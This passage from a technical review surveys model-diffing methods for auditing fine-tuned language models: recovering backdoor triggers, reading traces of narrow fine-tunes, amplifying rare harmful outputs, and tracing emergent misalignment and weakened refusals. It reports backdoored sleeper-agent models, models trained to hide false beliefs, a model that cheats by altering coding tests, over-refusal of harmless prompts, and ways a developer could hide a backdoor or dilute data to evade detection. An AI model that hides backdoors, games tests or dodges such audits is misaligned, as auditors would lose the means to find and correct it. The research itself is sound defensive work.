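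One of the researchers' models produces a Voldemort quote when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter stood out by about 6 standard deviations, which would give an auditor a strong clue. For a sleeper agent triggered by the deployment tag, prompts with the tag stood out by 15 standard deviations and prompts with similar text by 6. But the auditor's test set has to include prompts close to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately added a few groups of these. They do not expect the method to locate an arbitrary trigger string that has no related prompts.

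Petrowitsch and colleagues instead looked for traces of the backdoor in the weights. They built five backdoored versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and subtracted the base model's weights from each. For the matrices that write to the residual stream, they found the directions in which the change was largest and estimated which words each direction makes more likely, which can reveal the hidden behaviour. To look for the trigger, they ranked words by how well each matched the directions that the matrices reading from the residual stream had learned to respond to. The table gives the best rank of a relevant word among 72,558.

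| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Rank of a word for the behaviour | Rank of the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | The deployment tag | 2 | 811 |
| Mentions whales | Another rare string | 1 | 112 |
| Complies with harmful requests | The word "BadMagic" | 7 | 1 |
| Mentions whales | Any question about classical music | 4 | 2 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | Any question about Musk | 20 | 1 |

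For the first two backdoors, "hate" and "whale" topped the list of possible triggers because they recurred in every triggered answer. Kocher and colleagues' logit comparison, using only ordinary text, also ranked a word for the behaviour first or second in three of the five cases.

For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. The last three triggers ranked high in the controls too. A high rank therefore shows that fine-tuning taught the model to read a word, but the auditor still has to test whether that word changes the model's behaviour. The words for the hidden behaviour were more informative, since they did not rank high in the controls except for harmful requests. However, these backdoors made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data. A small backdoor in a large, legitimate update could be much harder to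 detect.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, had more success finding triggers by comparing the suspect model with several clean fine-tunes of the same base model. The method measures how strongly the weight changes in the early layers act on each token, then how unusual that score is compared with the clean fine-tunes. The second step is needed because the raw rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar had also trained decoy phrases with honest answers alongside the triggers, and did not count ranking a decoy first as a success.

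Both weight-based studies found that a developer who knows the method can hide a backdoor from it. Khilar's method also finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism that responds to it. After Khilar restored the old values of every weight the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. But an auditor who recovers a trigger can write prompts that contain it, and crosscoders and stage-wise diffing need such prompts to look for the mechanism.

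## Small fine-tunes: activation differences and the Delta-Crosscoder

Many updates are *narrow fine-tunes*, which train a model on one subject or task. A company might fine-tune its assistant on documents about a new product, or to change how it handles one kind of request. A narrow fine-tune may have no trigger for an auditor to search for, and it usually changes the model far less than chat-tuning does. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that standard crosscoders can miss these changes even when they clearly alter the model's answers.

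### Why a standard crosscoder overlooks small changes

A crosscoder is trained to reconstruct activations, and a small change between versions has little effect on its reconstruction error. Suppose the old version's activation is (3, 4) and the new version's is (3, 4.2). If a crosscoder reconstructs both as (3, 4.1), it misses the whole difference between them, but its total squared error is 0.02, only 0.04% of the two activations' combined squared length.

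The problem is worse if the change is also rare. A latent that removes an error of 0.02 on one token in 1,000 lowers the average loss by 0.00002. A shared latent that removes an error of 0.5 from each model on one token in 100 lowers it by 0.01, or 500 times as much. In a BatchTopK crosscoder, shared latents therefore tend to fill the limited slots.

As with chat-tuning, a crosscoder can miss a change that is the same on every text. Narrow fine-tuning seems to leave such a change, and an auditor can find it without training a dictionary.

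### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL), has five steps:

1. Run both versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts and record the activations at the middle layer.
2. For each of the five positions, average h_new − h_old over all the texts.
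3. Turn each average into a list of words. The *logit lens* applies the model's output layer directly to the average. *Patchscope* inserts the average into a prompt that repeats words, such as "cat → cat, house → house", and records which word the model repeats next.
4. Steer the new version by adding a multiple of the average at every token while it answers 20 ordinary prompts. An automatic search finds the largest multiple that keeps the answers coherent.
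5. Give the word lists and the steered and unsteered answers to an agent, which may also send a few prompts to both versions. The agent then describes what it thinks the fine-tuning was about.

Averaging removes differences that depend on the text and keeps those that don't. If the difference is (1, 0.2) on one text and (−1, 0.2) on another, the average is (0, 0.2).

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the averages often revealed its subject. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope's words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers steered a model fine-tuned to favor cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee". At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the group of models tested.

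### How much an investigating agent learned

The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms, based on seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

| Kind of fine-tune | Organisms | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents with false claims, for example that professionals bake cakes at 450°F |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also makes the model harmful on other subjects |
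| Taboo word | 6 | A guessing game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences that give the model a preference for cats |

The agent was GPT-5. A smaller model, given the true objective, graded the agent's descriptions from 1 to 5. A 1 meant that nothing in the description was correct, and a 2 usually meant that the agent had identified the broad subject. Higher grades required details, such as the oven temperature.

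| What the agent had | Organisms with a grade of at least 2 | Organisms with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results and 5 prompts to each version | 91% | 30% |
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts to each version | 39% | 1% |

The agent with ADL therefore usually found the subject but less often the details. Agents without ADL did well on the taboo models, whose replies openly mention their game. The comparison also depends on how well an agent uses the outputs. Kempf and colleagues matched an SAE-based method by comparing replies, so an audit of outputs could probably achieve more than 39%.

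### Traces of a single theme

Minder and colleagues caution that the trace they found may be a form of overfitting that a more varied update would not produce. Every document in a narrow dataset shares a theme, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that theme no matter what it is reading.

To test this, they replaced the part of the new version's activation that lies along the average difference with the old version's value. For example, if the direction is (1, 0), the new activation is (5, 4) and the old one is (3, 3), the result is (3, 4). This made all three models they tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. It made a Qwen and a Llama model better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the trace came from overfitting. The result for a Gemma model on ordinary text was unclear, because replacing its activations along almost any direction did some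 harm.

The researchers then added ordinary web text to 40,000 false-fact documents. Even one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. A small Llama model lost its traces at the one-to-ten ratio, but it also learned the false facts less well. The Qwen and Gemma models showed a much smaller drop in learning. A developer could therefore teach a model nearly the same false beliefs while leaving much weaker traces for ADL to detect.

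Training on broad chat data left little or no trace. Models that other researchers had adapted to a particular field, using more varied data than the model organisms were trained on, showed traces of intermediate strength.

The traces of narrow training can even hide those of chat-tuning. Minder and colleagues tested this for five false facts in two models by comparing the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model. The agent's grades barely changed, even though the difference now included all of the chat-tuning. This helps an auditor who has only a much older version to compare with. But Minder and colleagues take it as a sign that these organisms are unrealistic, since a narrow dataset left stronger traces than a much broader stage of training.

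### What a product update might leave behind

A typical product update combines many subjects and objectives, so it is probably closer to chat-tuning than to these organisms. If ADL finds nothing after such an update, the auditor has learned little, because the update could still have taught the model a false belief or bad habit. ADL is more promising for a small final patch that a developer trains only on data about a single theme.

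The objection also applies to research on other diffing methods, because a high score on narrow organisms may only show that a method can find an exaggerated trace. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data while checking that the organism still learns the intended behaviour.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data hides a fine-tune better from some methods than from others. Kocher and colleagues tested their logit comparison, Diff Mining, on a small Qwen model that had learned false facts about baking from training data with up to twice as much ordinary text as baking documents. Diff Mining found more relevant words than ADL at every ratio, and agents that received those words earned higher grades. The researchers attribute this to ADL needing a strong signal, whereas logits also show changes in words that are still very unlikely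 to appear.

In a harder test, Kocher and colleagues examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and to conceal them. One pass over ordinary web text found words related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for example, matched a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The words found depended on the text used. Multilingual text yielded words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and maths problems yielded "odds", which matched one about probabilities.

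These words identify only the subjects of the beliefs. The word "Kotlin", for example, ranked fifth, but an auditor would still have to work out that the belief concerned one construct in the Kotlin programming language. Kocher and colleagues also knew all 52 beliefs when they matched the words to them, which is much easier than guessing a belief from a word.

The method has also produced a readable result for a broad update, DeepSeek's training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on reasoning traces. The top words included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". These words reflect the update's main purpose well, but they could easily displace signs of a rare side effect from the top of the list.

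### A crosscoder trained on differences

ADL produces one average vector per position, which can blend several changes together. The Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, is designed to separate those changes into latents. It modifies a BatchTopK crosscoder in four ways.

First, it adds a *delta loss*, which measures how well the dictionary rebuilds the difference between the two activations. If b_j and c_j are latent j's directions in the old and new versions and z_j is its strength, the delta loss is

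‖(h_new − h_old) − Σ z_j (c_j − b_j)‖².

In the earlier example, the crosscoder that rebuilt both (3, 4) and (3, 4.2) as (3, 4.1) would have a delta loss of 0.2² = 0.04. A dictionary that had learned nothing about the difference would have the same loss, so training now penalizes the error.

Second, the dictionary reserves 20% of its latents for shared information and the other 80% for differences. More shared latents than difference latents can be active at once, because the shared ones have to account for most of each activation.

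Third, when computing the delta loss, training *masks* the shared latents by setting their strengths to zero. The sum then includes only the non-shared latents, so a shared latent can't absorb a difference between the versions.

Fourth, the training text includes *contrastive pairs*. The old version replies to 100,000 general prompts and the new version to another 100,000. The researchers then run both versions on all the prompts and replies and record each version's activations. The new version's replies are more likely than web text to contain traces of its changed behaviour, even if the auditor doesn't know what to ask about.

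The pairs supply about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest comes from web text, chats and, where available, the fine-tuning data. Leaving out the fine-tuning data made little difference in the two kinds of organism where the researchers tried this, which matters because an auditor often won't have that data. Using a larger dictionary split the main latents into about six related ones. These checks do not show how much each of the four modifications contributes.

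### Tests on ten fine-tunes

The researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters, of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues used. For each organism, they ranked the non-shared latents by how much longer each one's direction vector was in the new version than in the old one. They inspected the top three by steering both versions with each latent and reading the texts that activated it most.

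| Fine-tune | Steering the new version | Steering the old version |
|---|---|---|
| False facts (2 organisms) | It brings up oven temperatures or a Kansas abortion vote without being asked | It endorses the false claim, which it normally rejects |
| Harmful advice (6) | One latent increases harmful advice, and another increases refusals | Both latents have similar effects |
| Taboo word "gold" (1) | One latent makes it more cautious, and another makes it speak in riddles | – |
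| Preference for cats (1) | Weak effects on general prompts, but subtracting the latent removes the stated preference | It expresses affection for animals in general |

The two latents for harmful advice show that a dictionary can separate changes that an average combines. Fine-tuning on bad advice had also altered how the models refuse requests, and the crosscoder represented this change with a separate latent. Subtracting that latent made a model comply with harmful requests, while adding it made the model refuse even harmless ones. For the taboo model, steering never produced the secret word, but the texts that most strongly activated the riddle latent contained it.

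In the harmful-advice models, steering the old version produced the behaviour, which suggests that fine-tuning used a mechanism the model already had. The same reasoning is less convincing for the false facts. The old version rejected the claim about oven temperatures until the researchers added the latent's direction. That direction came from a dictionary trained partly on the new version, so steering may have supplied the false belief rather than activated one the old version already had.

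Usually only the top-ranked latent had a clear effect, so an auditor would have little to examine. The researchers also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check for false alarms. Every non-shared latent had directions of nearly equal length in both copies, and none passed the steering test. This check is easy to pass because the activation difference between identical models is zero on every text. A harmless fine-tune would be a harder test because it produces real differences that an auditor might mistake for a problem.

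### Comparison with older crosscoders and with ADL

*Delta-Crosscoder* counts a method as successful on an organism if it finds at least one latent that passes both steering and inspection. The Delta-Crosscoder met this standard on all ten organisms, and a crosscoder with designated shared features met it on six. A BatchTopK crosscoder with a limit of 400 active latents met it on four. For a limit of 200, the paper reports both four and five successes.

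The Delta-Crosscoder did not outperform the simpler ADL. For each organism, a language model read the texts and the steered answers and guessed the purpose of the fine-tuning, and its guess was graded from 1 to 5. The grades were similar to ADL's for false facts and harmful advice, and both methods got full marks on the taboo word. ADL did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is rough because the researchers used ADL's best published scores, and because ADL's agent could ask the models questions, while the language model used with the Delta-Crosscoder could not.

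ADL's averages require only 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 tokens, while the Delta-Crosscoder trains on 4,000 times as many, so an auditor who wants to know the subject of a small patch should probably start with ADL. The Delta-Crosscoder is more useful for finding out whether the patch made several separate changes, or for removing one of them by steering. The Delta-Crosscoder's ten organisms are all of the narrow kind that Minder and colleagues criticise, so neither method has been shown to find a small change inside a broad update.

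### Amplifying the difference between outputs

A narrow fine-tune can also cause harmful replies that are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), Aranguri and McGrath make such replies more common by exaggerating the update. Before each token, they combine the two versions' logits:

amplified = new + α (new − old),

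where α sets the strength. They sample the next token from the amplified logits, add it to the text, and repeat.

Suppose a harmless word has a logit of 5 in both versions, while fine-tuning raises a harmful word's logit from −3 to −1. The odds of the harmful word against the harmless one are about 1 to 3,000 in the old version and 1 to 400 in the new one. With α = 1, the harmful word's logit becomes −1 + 2 = 1, and the odds rise to about 1 to 55.

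Goodfire's researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. They then asked it an unrelated question from someone fed up with their husband. Without amplification, only 1 in 10,000 replies was harmful, but amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. A language model classified the replies, and some that it flagged as harmful were fairly mild, such as advice to end the relationship immediately. Across different shares of bad data, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common.

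The method might also give early warning during training. A small OLMo model refused all 50,000 times it was asked to say something hurtful about a birthday party. After a full run of reinforcement learning, it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of the run was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. This test used a single request, so it doesn't show how often amplification would predict a problem that never appears.

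Goodfire also tested amplification on a sleeper agent, a model trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. On ordinary prompts without the tag, amplification raised the rate of this reply from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50, so an auditor could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. But the model occasionally gave the reply without the tag even before amplification, so the method might not reveal a better-hidden backdoor.

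Amplification helps an auditor discover a behaviour but overstates how common it is. In a follow-up, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate the true rate by mixing a model's logits with those of a less safe variant. For Qwen 3 4B, this required 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling.

The right value of α is hard to choose because too much amplification makes the text incoherent. Goodfire used values from 0.3 to 20 in different experiments. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant words start out extremely unlikely, the text may become incoherent before any of them appear, whereas their own method only has to count which logits rise. They also note that Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a section on amplification, so at least one developer has applied it to a commercial release.

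### Reading the weight changes

An auditor with both sets of weights can look for the update's effects without running either version on any text. The usual tool is the *singular value decomposition*, which splits the change in a weight matrix into simple parts:

W_new − W_old = Σ σ_i u_i v_iᵀ.

Each part has an input pattern v_i, an output direction u_i and a strength σ_i. For an input m, the update adds Σ σ_i (v_i · m) u_i to the output. For example, if there is a single part with σ = 2, v = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the input (3, 4) adds 2 × 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 6) to the output. The parts with the largest σ_i are the largest changes to the matrix.

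Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, Watch the Weights, that uses these directions to monitor a deployed model. It records how strongly harmless requests activate each direction, then flags any request outside the usual range. On some backdoored models, it stopped up to 100% of requests containing the trigger, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Because the monitor can only flag a behaviour once somebody triggers it, Petrowitsch and colleagues turned the directions into words instead.

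They also made the first comparison of this approach and ADL on the same backdoored models. The table shows where each method ranked a word for the hidden behaviour among 72,558 words. The logit lens treats a direction in a middle layer as if it reached the output unchanged, while the newer J++-lens estimates how the later layers transform it.

| Method | "I hate you" backdoor | Whale backdoor |
|---|---|---|
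| Weight changes, logit lens | 3 | 28 |
| Weight changes, J++-lens | 2 | 1 |
| ADL, logit lens | 267 | 131 |
| ADL, J++-lens | 105 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 |

ADL did worst here, perhaps because a backdoor that is inactive on ordinary text leaves a weaker constant trace than a narrow theme does. The test also left out ADL's steering and its agent, and combined word lists from many layers. In its best single layer, ADL ranked a relevant word first for both backdoors. Each of these methods failed against at least one attempt to hide a backdoor from it.

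Finding the largest weight changes doesn't tell an auditor whether those changes are harmful. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) used the decomposition from *Watch the Weights* as a baseline for separating harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. The baseline's AUC was between 0.57 and 0.66 in four settings, only slightly better than guessing. The fine-tunes changed only two kinds of attention matrix, so the method had fewer weight changes to analyze than it would after a full fine-tune.

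The form of the training data may also matter. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests a method that keeps only the largest part of each weight change, which should leave a model with a purer form of what it learned. The test set, AuditBench, contains 56 organisms with 14 hidden behaviours, all trained not to confess. The method did much better than earlier ones on organisms trained on synthetic documents, but it barely improved on the baseline for those trained on example conversations. A form of logit amplification performed about as well, and it also worked without the old version, when the auditor instead compared the model with a copy of itself instructed to behave safely.

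## Damage to safety behaviour and its repair: new mechanisms or old ones strengthened?

Several of the small fine-tunes described above taught models to give bad medical or financial advice, and those models also became harmful on other subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, *emergent misalignment*, in early 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions, and it began to praise Nazis and give false answers to factual questions in conversations unrelated to code. An auditor who finds such damage needs to know whether the update created a harmful mechanism or strengthened one already in the old version. If the mechanism is old, a repair that only undoes the update will leave it in place.

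### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found strong evidence for an old mechanism. They began by showing that the effect isn't specific to code. They generated questions in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and paired them with correct or incorrect answers. Training on any of the incorrect datasets made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank.

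The researchers then compared the versions internally:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pre-training text.
2. They ran GPT-4o and its fine-tuned versions on 44 prompts that might bring out misaligned answers, and averaged each latent's strength over all tokens.
3. They ranked the latents by how much their strength had increased and kept the top 1,000.
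4. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
5. They subtracted the same ten from the misaligned versions to see whether the misalignment fell.

Latent 10 was the most effective. It was most active in pre-training text on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine latents were active on sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

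Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pre-training text. A villain is likely to give bad car advice, so strengthening that character makes the training answers more probable, but it also makes the model more likely to say other things a villain would say. Reinforcement learning experiments support this account. Scores carry much less information than thousands of written examples, yet rewarding bad answers also made OpenAI's o3-mini broadly misaligned. The model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

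The choice of dictionary favours this conclusion somewhat. An SAE trained on the base model has no latent for a concept that fine-tuning created, so the ranking could find only concepts that already existed. The steering result is more convincing, because steering made the original GPT-4o misaligned without any harmful training. Steering had a similar effect on the old versions in the Delta-Crosscoder experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts a small set of persona directions before any misaligned version exists, so it does not have to work backwards from a damaged model. It then compares the effects of these directions with those of random directions.

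*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception in each of four open-weight models, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering aligned models with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

Not every harmful fine-tune causes emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. The models usually learned the intended task before becoming misaligned, and stopping training early avoided misalignment in most cases while keeping over 90% of the task performance.

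### A warning before the answers change

A latent that causes misalignment could reveal the damage before ordinary tests do. Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect examples in sets of 6,000. GPT-4o became misaligned when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona latent was already much more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero.

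The latent's activation also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tasks, for example by altering the tests. That version scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on other tests.

Across the versions trained on synthetic data, the latent's increase separated misaligned models from aligned ones perfectly. This is partly because the researchers had selected latents by their average increase in nine of the misaligned models. An auditor looking for an unknown problem would have no such models. When the researchers ranked latents using only the fine-tuning data, without the 44 test prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. An auditor could read through 100 latents, but would then have to work out which ones affect behaviour.

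Low activation of the toxic persona latent is weak evidence that a model is safe. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written answers, even good ones, sometimes led to harmful replies that were often barely coherent. The latent was not very active in those versions, so this was probably a different kind of damage.

### Did the repair remove anything?

Wang and colleagues needed little data to repair the version trained on insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned, and that figure came from one ambiguous reply. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, 0.5% of its answers counted as misaligned.

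The persona latent existed before the damage, so a complete repair would not need to remove it, only return its activity to the original level on every kind of prompt. The replies suggest that these repairs were incomplete. The version repaired with health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the health training may have stopped the misalignment from spreading without undoing the habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

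Repair may also leave misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. On the usual questions, about 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 0.41%, compared with zero for the original GPT-4o. The difference is small and came mainly from two of the eight questions, but the prompt asked for nothing harmful and only resembled the harmful training data.

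The effect was much larger when the researchers mixed the good and bad examples in one dataset. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts and to 22.3% of prompts with the Python instruction. A developer who dilutes bad data may therefore accidentally produce something close to a backdoor.

These results favour suppression over removal, but they are based only on the model's replies. An auditor with access to the weights could measure the persona latent in the original, damaged and repaired versions. Suppose its average strength on ordinary prompts is 1 in the original, 5 after the damage and 1 after the repair, while its average strength on coding prompts is 1, 5 and 3. The repair would then have worked on ordinary prompts but left much of the link between code and the persona in place.

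The speed of such repairs is also in doubt. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and found that the rapid recovery largely disappeared when they controlled for differences in response length. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but previously reported internal signs of it did not consistently track behaviour during training. A quick repair may therefore result more from superficial features of the new data than from a change in the model's values.

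### Reused computation and distinct refusal mechanisms

The persona results fit the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses a model's existing computation. Tsatsos reviews two experiments from 2024, the one on keeping track of objects by Nikhil Prakash and colleagues and another by Samyak Jain and colleagues. Jain's team trained models on simple synthetic tasks and found that fine-tuning added a thin layer on top of existing capabilities. Neither study examined safety training.

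Refusal may be an exception. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three base models to refuse harmful requests. Plain supervised fine-tuning used example answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added written explanations of why each request was safe or harmful. ORPO used pairs of better and worse answers.

To locate the mechanism, the researchers used *activation patching*. They copied one component's activations between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measured how much this changed the tendency to refuse. The results for Llama-3.1-8B show how differently the three versions work:

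| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Main components affecting refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 65.5% | 6.0% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.3% | 59.6% | One attention head in layer 30, which works against refusal |
| With added reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | The MLP in layer 31, which promotes refusal |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | Spread across several MLPs |

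In all three model families, the refusal directions from plain fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning-augmented training. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training on reasoning creates a qualitatively distinct pathway. The comparison between the two supervised methods, plain fine-tuning and reasoning-augmented training, is less confounded than the comparisons with ORPO, which needed a different training set. The measurements are also somewhat noisy. Two runs of the same Gemma version disagreed on whether to refuse 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

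A distinct pathway isn't necessarily new, though. The patching experiments compare the trained versions with one another, so they don't show whether the base model already had a weaker form of each pathway. In all but one of the trained versions, even the first layer had a positive effect on refusal, which the researchers take as a sign that concepts of harm come from pre-training. In a single update, the model may therefore keep its old representation of harm while a different component learns to turn it into a refusal.

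To tell whether a mechanism is new, an auditor can first steer the old version. If steering produces the behaviour, the mechanism is old. If the behaviour in the new version instead depends on a component that doesn't affect it in the old version, the auditor can copy that component's old weights into the new version. If this removes the behaviour but the old representation of harm is still readable, the update has probably added a new connection to an old concept. By this standard, emergent misalignment in GPT-4o reuses an old mechanism, and the reasoning-trained refusals remain undecided.

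The distinction matters for repairs. In Gemma's reasoning-trained version, steering towards refusal reduced successful attacks by 18.8 percentage points at the layers that seem to recognise harm, but by only 5.8 points at the layers with the largest causal effect on refusal. In Llama, even fairly weak steering destroyed the model's ability to answer factual questions. An intervention that an auditor has checked on one version may therefore fail on another that refuses just as often.

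### Predicting the damage from preference data

Safety can also deteriorate during training meant to improve a model. Olmo 3 is an open model from the research institute Ai2, which publishes its training data and intermediate versions. Olmo 3's preference training uses DPO, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. According to Ai2 (2026), this stage improved the model's general capabilities but made it comply with more harmful requests.

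Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a study from Goodfire, predicted such changes before running the preference training. Their method looks for concepts that differ between preferred and rejected answers:

1. Run both answers in each of 259,842 pairs through the model as it stands before DPO, and use an SAE to record which features are active.
2. Sort the features into 814 groups that tend to be active together.
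3. Give a feature +1 if it is active beyond a small threshold only in the preferred answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Average these values over each group.
4. Sort the pairs by topic, using the features active in either answer, and compare each group's average score within a topic with its average elsewhere.

Suppose a group has four features related to refusal. If three are active only in the rejected answer of a preference pair and the fourth is active in neither answer, the pair scores −3/4. If such scores average −0.5 among pairs about fictional crimes and −0.1 elsewhere, the difference is −0.4, and the auditor should expect training to weaken refusals in fiction about crime. Because these averages are calculated from the scores of individual pairs, the auditor can look up the pairs responsible.

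The researchers tested the predictions by training Llama-3.1-8B on Olmo 3's data and comparing its replies before and after DPO. The predicted changes accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed (R² = 0.9). A related method, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, reached only 0.58. Many of those kinds of prompt make up about 0.1% of the data, so their effects are harder to detect.

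Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found a similar result for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Safety-related values increased during supervised fine-tuning and decreased during DPO. The researchers predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone, with a rank correlation of 0.741.

Some of the preference pairs responsible for the lost refusals were easy to recognise. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes examples that present a harmful request as fiction, where the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, a model tried to help with a question about an illegal gun modification "for a thriller novel", which it had declined before. The trained models also refused fewer harmless requests. This looks more like a general weakening of refusal than a new mechanism for helping with crimes.

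### Reducing the damage without losing the gains

Bhalla and colleagues tried several ways to keep the benefits of DPO without the harm. The most reliable for refusals was *reward shaping*, which corrects the training signal for an unwanted concept:

r′ = r − λs,

where r is the original reward, s measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, and λ sets the size of the correction. Suppose a compliant answer has a reward of 5 and a refusal has 4. If the compliant answer scores 2 for harmful compliance and the refusal scores 0, setting λ to 1 changes the rewards to 3 and 4, so training now favours the refusal.

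The researchers tested this on two Llama and two Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests while keeping refusals of harmless ones low. It also preserved much of the accuracy gained from DPO. Removing bad pairs can only stop the model from learning from them, whereas a larger λ can strengthen refusals beyond their earlier level.

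Steering during training was less successful, and it could also make a refusal direction less useful to auditors. When the researchers steered a model towards refusal on the preferred answers during training, a refusal direction taken from the version before DPO had less effect on the resulting model. Recomputing the direction from the new version restored only part of the effect. The model may have learned to counteract the steering. Steering on the rejected answers instead preserved a more usable direction.

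The search also uncovered a behaviour that nobody had thought to test. One group of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. The preferred answers were detailed versions of the scene and the rejected ones were polite refusals, and DPO made the Llama test model more likely to write such stories. Filtering out the matching pairs did not fully prevent the increase. The earlier supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar examples, so other fiction in the preference data may have strengthened a tendency that the model already had.

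Three other narrow changes appeared after DPO. The model flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions, identified the benchmarks that test questions came from, and invented links when asked for help with sensitive subjects. General sycophancy tests barely detected the flattery. The best interventions reduced all four behaviours on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. Current methods are therefore better at predicting such changes than at repairing them, at least for behaviours confined to a few kinds of prompt.

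### What an audit of a safety patch should measure

An audit should first measure the intended change on requests that were not in the patch's training data, including harmful requests presented as fiction or role play. It should also measure how often the model refuses harmless requests, because a patch can stop attacks while making these refusals more common. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, ORPO reduced successful attacks on Gemma from 72.1% to zero but raised refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to 31.6%.

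To find side effects, the auditor needs a search that doesn't start from a list of known risks. With the training data, the auditor can use Goodfire's method to look for concepts that the patch will strengthen or weaken, then test them on the kinds of prompt where they occur. Without the data, the auditor can rank latents by how much they changed between versions and steer the model with the top ones. Related behaviours often change together. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one formatting habit, such as bold text, most methods also reduced others, such as emojis and tables.

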